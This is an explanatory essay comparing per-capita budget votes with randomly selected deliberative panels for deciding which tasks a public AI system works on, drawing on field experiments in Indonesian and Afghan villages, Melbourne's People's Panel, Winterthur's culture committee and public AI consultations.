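A per-capita budget can collect figures from a million people, most of whom will have thought about them for only a few minutes. A deliberative panel usually consists of a few dozen citizens, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it over several days before recommending anything. An operator can learn from a budget how much people want of each thing, such as 30 per cent of the AI system's hours for flood forecasting. A panel can give reasons and set conditions. For example, it might accept an AI assistant in a benefits office only if an official checks every refusal, a condition that a citizen can't set by dividing up her share of the hours.

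### Votes and meetings in 299 villages

Preliminary searches found no experiment comparing a budget vote with a panel chosen by lot. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned villages to choose public projects either by direct vote or at a meeting.

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for infrastructure money. Each village proposed two projects, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. In every village, meetings in each hamlet (a cluster of houses) nominated the options. In 17 villages, all adults could then vote, and the option with the most votes won. In the other 32, hamlet representatives and village leaders decided at a meeting.

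*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) studied 250 Afghan villages with grants that averaged about $30,000. In each village, an elected council drew up a list of projects. Half the villages voted by secret ballot and funded the most popular projects that the grant could cover. The rest held an open meeting, after which the council chose which projects to fund.

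| | Indonesia | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of voters | 807 (79% of those eligible) | 251 (about 60% of adults) |
| Average attendance at the meeting | 48 | 143 villagers and 12 council members |
| Effect of voting on projects | Same types of village-wide project; women's projects moved to poorer hamlets | Leaders' favourites came first less often |
| Effect of voting on satisfaction | Large rise | Modest rise |

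In Indonesia, roads and bridges made up 59 per cent of village-wide projects where villagers chose by vote and 61 per cent where they chose at meetings. Voting changed the women's projects more. It moved them to poorer hamlets, but also seems to have shifted them towards the types of project that village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that leaders had more say over nominations in the poorer hamlets, and that women there would rather have any project nearby than a better one too far away to use.

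Satisfaction rose even where the choice of project did not change. The share of villagers who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the voting villages, and the effect remained when Olken controlled for the project's type and location. Men, who had no vote on the women's project, were not significantly happier with it, so the higher satisfaction probably came from taking part. But villagers answered before they knew whether their project would be funded, and fewer than a quarter of the projects were.

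In Afghanistan, researchers asked people beforehand which project they wanted most. In villages that chose projects at meetings, the leading men's favourite got first priority 37 per cent of the time and the leading women's favourite 25 per cent. Voting reduced these figures by about 15 and 11 points respectively. Beath and his co-authors conclude that voting limits capture by local elites. It is less clear whose wishes prevailed instead. Ordinary men's favourites came first seven points less often under voting, though that difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had not asked ordinary women what they wanted. The published version, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), also found no systematic evidence that projects chosen by vote did more good on average.

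These meetings were very different from panels chosen by lot. In Indonesia, most of the people attending were officials, neighbourhood heads and delegates of village groups. At the Afghan meetings, about half the council members spoke, compared with one in eight of the village men and one in twenty of the women, and in 35 per cent of meetings the council members made the choice alone. A panel chosen by lot leaves out officials and local representatives, or at least gives them no special place, and it normally has facilitators who encourage quieter members to speak. The votes also differed from per-capita budgets, because nobody had an amount to divide.

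The experiments are still relevant to public AI because a meeting where a ministry invites laboratories, companies and campaign groups to discuss its priorities is much more like an Afghan village meeting than a panel chosen by lot. A vote would probably reduce the influence of the people who usually speak.

### Melbourne's ten-year budget

In 2014, the City of Melbourne asked a People's Panel of 43 randomly selected residents, business owners and students to recommend how to raise and spend the city's money over the next ten years. The ten-year plan covered about A$4 billion of spending, and the consultation had a budget of A$150,000, according to Clear Horizon's *Evaluation of the community engagement process for the 10 Year Financial Plan* (2015). More than 600 people first gave their views at events or through an online simulator in which they drew up a city budget. The panel then met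 six times between August and November. Its members received reports on the wider consultation, questioned officials and outside experts, and asked for further information.

The City of Melbourne's *People's Panel Report on the 10 Year Financial Plan* (2014) sets out the panel's 11 main recommendations. The panel wanted the city to raise property taxes by inflation plus up to 2.5 per cent a year, sell property it did not need, cut spending on new building works by 10 per cent and do more about climate change. It also gave reasons, arguing that borrowing for new infrastructure was fair because the future residents who used it would help repay the debt. A minority objected to more one-way streets, saying they could hold up traffic and business.

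An operator could learn a lot from reasoning like this but could not use it to divide a year's compute. The panel said climate work should get the "necessary (increased) funding" but gave no figure. Panels can produce numbers, as this one did for taxes, efficiency savings and building works. But it is much harder for 43 people to agree on a share for every item than to agree that one item deserves more.

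The council seems to have adopted nearly all of the panel's recommendations. The Fifth Estate, an Australian news site, reported that only the tax rise was left out of the plan, mainly because the state government intended to cap such rises. Southbank Local News' *Council listens to its people's panel* reports that councillors endorsed the recommendations unanimously. But the number adopted probably overstates the panel's influence. Some recommendations were easy to adopt, such as keeping community services at their current level. The panel was worried about the high cost of redeveloping the Queen Victoria Market and recommended only that the city consider funding it if a realistic study supported it, but the council put $80 million into the redevelopment in the following year's budget. The plan also contained the council's largest programme of building works, although the panel had asked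 for a cut. The programme may still have been smaller than in an earlier draft.

### Panels and consultations on AI

Developers have mostly asked the public how AI models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a test model on the rules that attracted broad support, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The model did as well as a comparison model in language and mathematics and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about people with disabilities, to the rules for its public Claude models. The participants did not discuss the rules with one another, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a panel. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people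 around the world with its own rules for its models and changed some of the rules.

In 2024, Taiwan's government held an "alignment assembly", the Collective Intelligence Project's term for public deliberation on AI. It invited people by random text message, and about 450 of them met in small online groups to discuss what to do about deceptive AI-generated content. Later that year, Taiwan passed a law requiring online platforms to check who was paying for advertisements, a measure participants had supported. The government already had strong reasons to act against fraud, so it is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed.

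More recent exercises have produced proposals but little action so far. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in November 2025 and made 20 proposals. It also describes an accompanying survey of 734 people. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first report, and that the committee's vice-chair was still calling on the government to set one up in June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent assembly for the United Kingdom.

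California opened a consultation on AI and work to all its residents in May 2026. People first answered questions and suggested ideas online. Under the plan in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026), a smaller group meant to reflect the state's workforce then discussed the ideas in live forums. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the strongest support: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so whether they do will depend largely on his successor.

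Preliminary searches found no panel or consultation that decided which problems a public AI system works on, though one may exist. People's agreement on rules of conduct is weak evidence that they could agree on tasks. A rule against bias applies to every task, so nobody has to give up a favourite project to support it, and a Californian can support all three of the state's themes at once. But hours the system spends on an antibiotic can't be spent on flood forecasting, so choosing tasks means turning down some people's projects.

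### Who sits on the panel, and who briefs it?

A small panel can miss a small group. If 2 per cent of a country's people speak a minority language, there is a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) that a panel of 40 chosen at random will include none of them. Under the Method of Equal Shares, those speakers control 2 per cent of the hours as long as they vote at the same rate as everyone else. Organisers can reserve seats on a panel, but they have to know beforehand which groups will matter. They can also hold a much larger discussion in many small groups. *California Considers*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a discussion of this kind held online with more than 700 people.

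Panels chosen by lot are still partly self-selected, because people can decline. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, organisers of a culture committee wrote to 250 residents and 42 agreed to join. California's organisers held their lottery among people who had already taken part online and said they were interested, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. Residents who distrust the government or have no spare time are probably missing from both. Budgets have the same problem, but voting takes minutes rather than the days a panel requires.

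Critics also worry that whoever briefs the panel will steer it. This is a serious concern with AI, since many of the experts work for laboratories or suppliers with a stake in the result. A panel can defend itself by choosing some of its own witnesses and publishing minority reports, as Melbourne's did. Voters with budgets are in a weaker position because they read a short description written by the same experts and have nobody to question.

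The hardest objection to a panel is that nobody elected it and nobody can dismiss it. The Indonesian villagers were more satisfied with much the same projects when they had voted for them, and a national panel would leave out nearly everyone. In Melbourne the panel only advised and an elected council decided, which solves the legitimacy problem but lets the council ignore any advice it dislikes. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a much larger role for a panel, arguing that a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Such an assembly would need a strong claim to speak for people who had never heard of it. But a budget vote in which 3 per cent of residents take part also has a weak mandate, and its voters are self-selected.

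### Winterthur's culture committee

Winterthur's Kultur Komitee has combined a panel with individual budgets. A foundation for art, culture and history set it up in 2021 to let residents distribute about 400,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a year to cultural projects. Each member received CHF 500 for taking part in the 2025 round. Four of the 42 members dropped out. The remaining 38 had a median age of 52, and about 60 per cent had a university-level education.

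The committee had tried a simpler combination in 2024. Members voted online, and Equal Shares allocated half the money to 17 projects. They then met, made one small change to that result and chose 18 more projects through group discussion. According to *Komitee Equal Shares*, members therefore spent their discussion on borderline cases and hardly examined the most popular projects. Some were also unsure whether to vote for what they liked or for what the city needed.

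The 2025 committee openly gave members both roles. Members first agreed on eight goals for the money and voted on how much weight each should get. Curiosity and learning got the most, at 19 per cent, and tradition and history the least, at 6 per cent. Members also voted on how to divide the budget between these goals and their individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent for the goals, but the average was almost exactly 50, so they split the budget evenly. Each member therefore had an account of about CHF 5,000, and curiosity and learning had one of about CHF 36,000.

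On the decision day in March 2025, 36 members spent the morning in groups. Each group discussed how well the proposals served one goal and gave points to the best. In the afternoon, each member divided 20 points among at least three projects of their choice. The count used a version of Equal Shares that treated the goals as extra voters with larger accounts. A touring puppet theatre that needed CHF 14,893 won with points from 17 members and from the groups, although neither source would have been enough alone. Afterwards, everyone could look up a receipt showing which accounts had paid for what.

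The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals for a total of CHF 378,901. The researchers compared this with what the greedy rule would have funded using either set of points.

| Points counted | Rule | Projects funded | Average grant (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes only | Greedy | 35 | 10,855 |
| Group points only | Greedy | 33 | 11,476 |
| Both | Equal Shares variant | 43 | 8,812 |

The comparison changes both the points and the counting rule, so it cannot isolate the effect of discussion. The researchers also scored how well each set of projects served the eight goals. The actual result scored 86, and the alternatives scored 71 and 68.5. But this lead is roughly in line with the number of extra projects in the actual result, and the score is weak evidence of whether those projects were better.

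Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part. Several members did not understand the count, which the organisers had to explain in a hurry at the end of the day. One of the study's two authors works for the foundation and the other helped design the process, so a more detached evaluation might have been less favourable.

#### How discussion affected the votes

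The Winterthur data give some idea of how discussion changes people's choices. Before the meeting, each member rated about 30 proposals at home. A proposal rated one standard deviation higher had 69 per cent better odds of getting points from that member in the final vote. Support from the member's own groups had a similar or slightly larger effect, and broad support from other groups nearly tripled the odds. Members seem to have kept their own tastes while giving considerable weight to what others thought. However, some of this pattern would have appeared without discussion, because a good proposal tends to impress both groups and individuals.

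Members had also seen the other groups' points before they voted, so they could vote strategically. One crossed off every project that had already done very well in the groups. Another ignored projects that had no chance. Members were less likely to give individual points to projects with more group support than early ratings would suggest, as one would expect if they were leaving others to support those projects. Where independent judgement matters, the researchers suggest hiding the group results until everyone has voted. This applies to a vote on public AI, for the same reason that running totals should stay secret.

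Deliberative polls are a better test because they survey people before and after discussion and compare them with people who did not take part. In America in One Room, held in 2019, more than 500 voters spent a weekend discussing national policy, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided them. California Considers used two comparison groups, one that watched the video briefing and one that did not, so researchers can separate the effect of talking from the effect of learning facts. If a briefing alone accounts for most of the change, an operator could show one to every voter for far less than it would cost to bring them together.

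A panel can also stop thinking like the people it represents as its members learn more. After hearing from flood scientists, it may want 45 per cent of the hours for forecasting while the public still wants 30. The panel is better informed, but the public has not heard what changed the panel's mind.

### Should the panel come before the vote or after it?

A panel can first write the list of projects, then let the public decide how to spend the budget. It can question experts about feasibility, merge duplicates and attach conditions, such as requiring a benefits-office assistant to include a right of appeal. Voters then have a shorter list to read, along with the panel's reasons. But they cannot choose projects the panel left out. The Indonesian women's vote had a similar limit, because it gave poorer women more influence over a list that others may have shaped.

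Panel members also have a heavy workload. Winterthur's had 121 proposals to consider, and they spent much of their decision day reading ones they had not seen before. The researchers recommend groups of four to six people with no more than 20 projects each. AI projects would take longer to understand than projects such as puppet theatres.

If the public spends first, the panel has to examine only the winning proposals, which in Winterthur would have meant 43 instead of 121. It can also look for harm that the ballots do not show, such as an assistant that delays payments to 15 people who never supported it. But the panel may change too little or too much. The 2024 committee changed almost nothing when it reviewed its online vote, though its members were checking their own choices. A panel with no limits on what it can change could overturn the vote, and citizens would soon learn that their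 budgets were only advisory.

What happens to a rejected project's hours therefore matters a great deal. Suppose Equal Shares funds the assistant, flood forecasting and the speech model in the invented town, and the panel rejects the assistant as unsafe. If the operator removes it and recounts the ballots, its 55 supporters get all 550 of their hours back and can fund the antibiotic search instead. If the panel could reassign the assistant's 400 hours itself, those 55 citizens might get nothing they voted for.

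A town could also follow Winterthur and split the budget equally between citizens and a panel. Each citizen would then have five hours, and the panel would have 500. The supporters of flood forecasting would hold only 150 of the 300 hours they need, and the speech model's supporters 75 of 150. The other 55 citizens would hold 275, too few for either of their projects. The panel could fund any of the four projects without any voter's support. The equal split therefore gives the panel far more power, because it allocates all its hours together. Winterthur avoided this because it divided the groups' half among eight goals and the same people sat in the groups and cast the votes. Hardly any voters would have a seat on a national panel of 40.

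For public AI, the safest arrangement is probably a panel that lists the candidate projects, a vote in which every citizen has an equal budget, and a narrow review of the winners. Citizens should be able to restore a feasible project that the panel has dropped, for instance by collecting enough signatures. The panel should publish its conditions before the vote and reject a winner only for breaking one of them. Otherwise it could find a reason to object after seeing which projects won.
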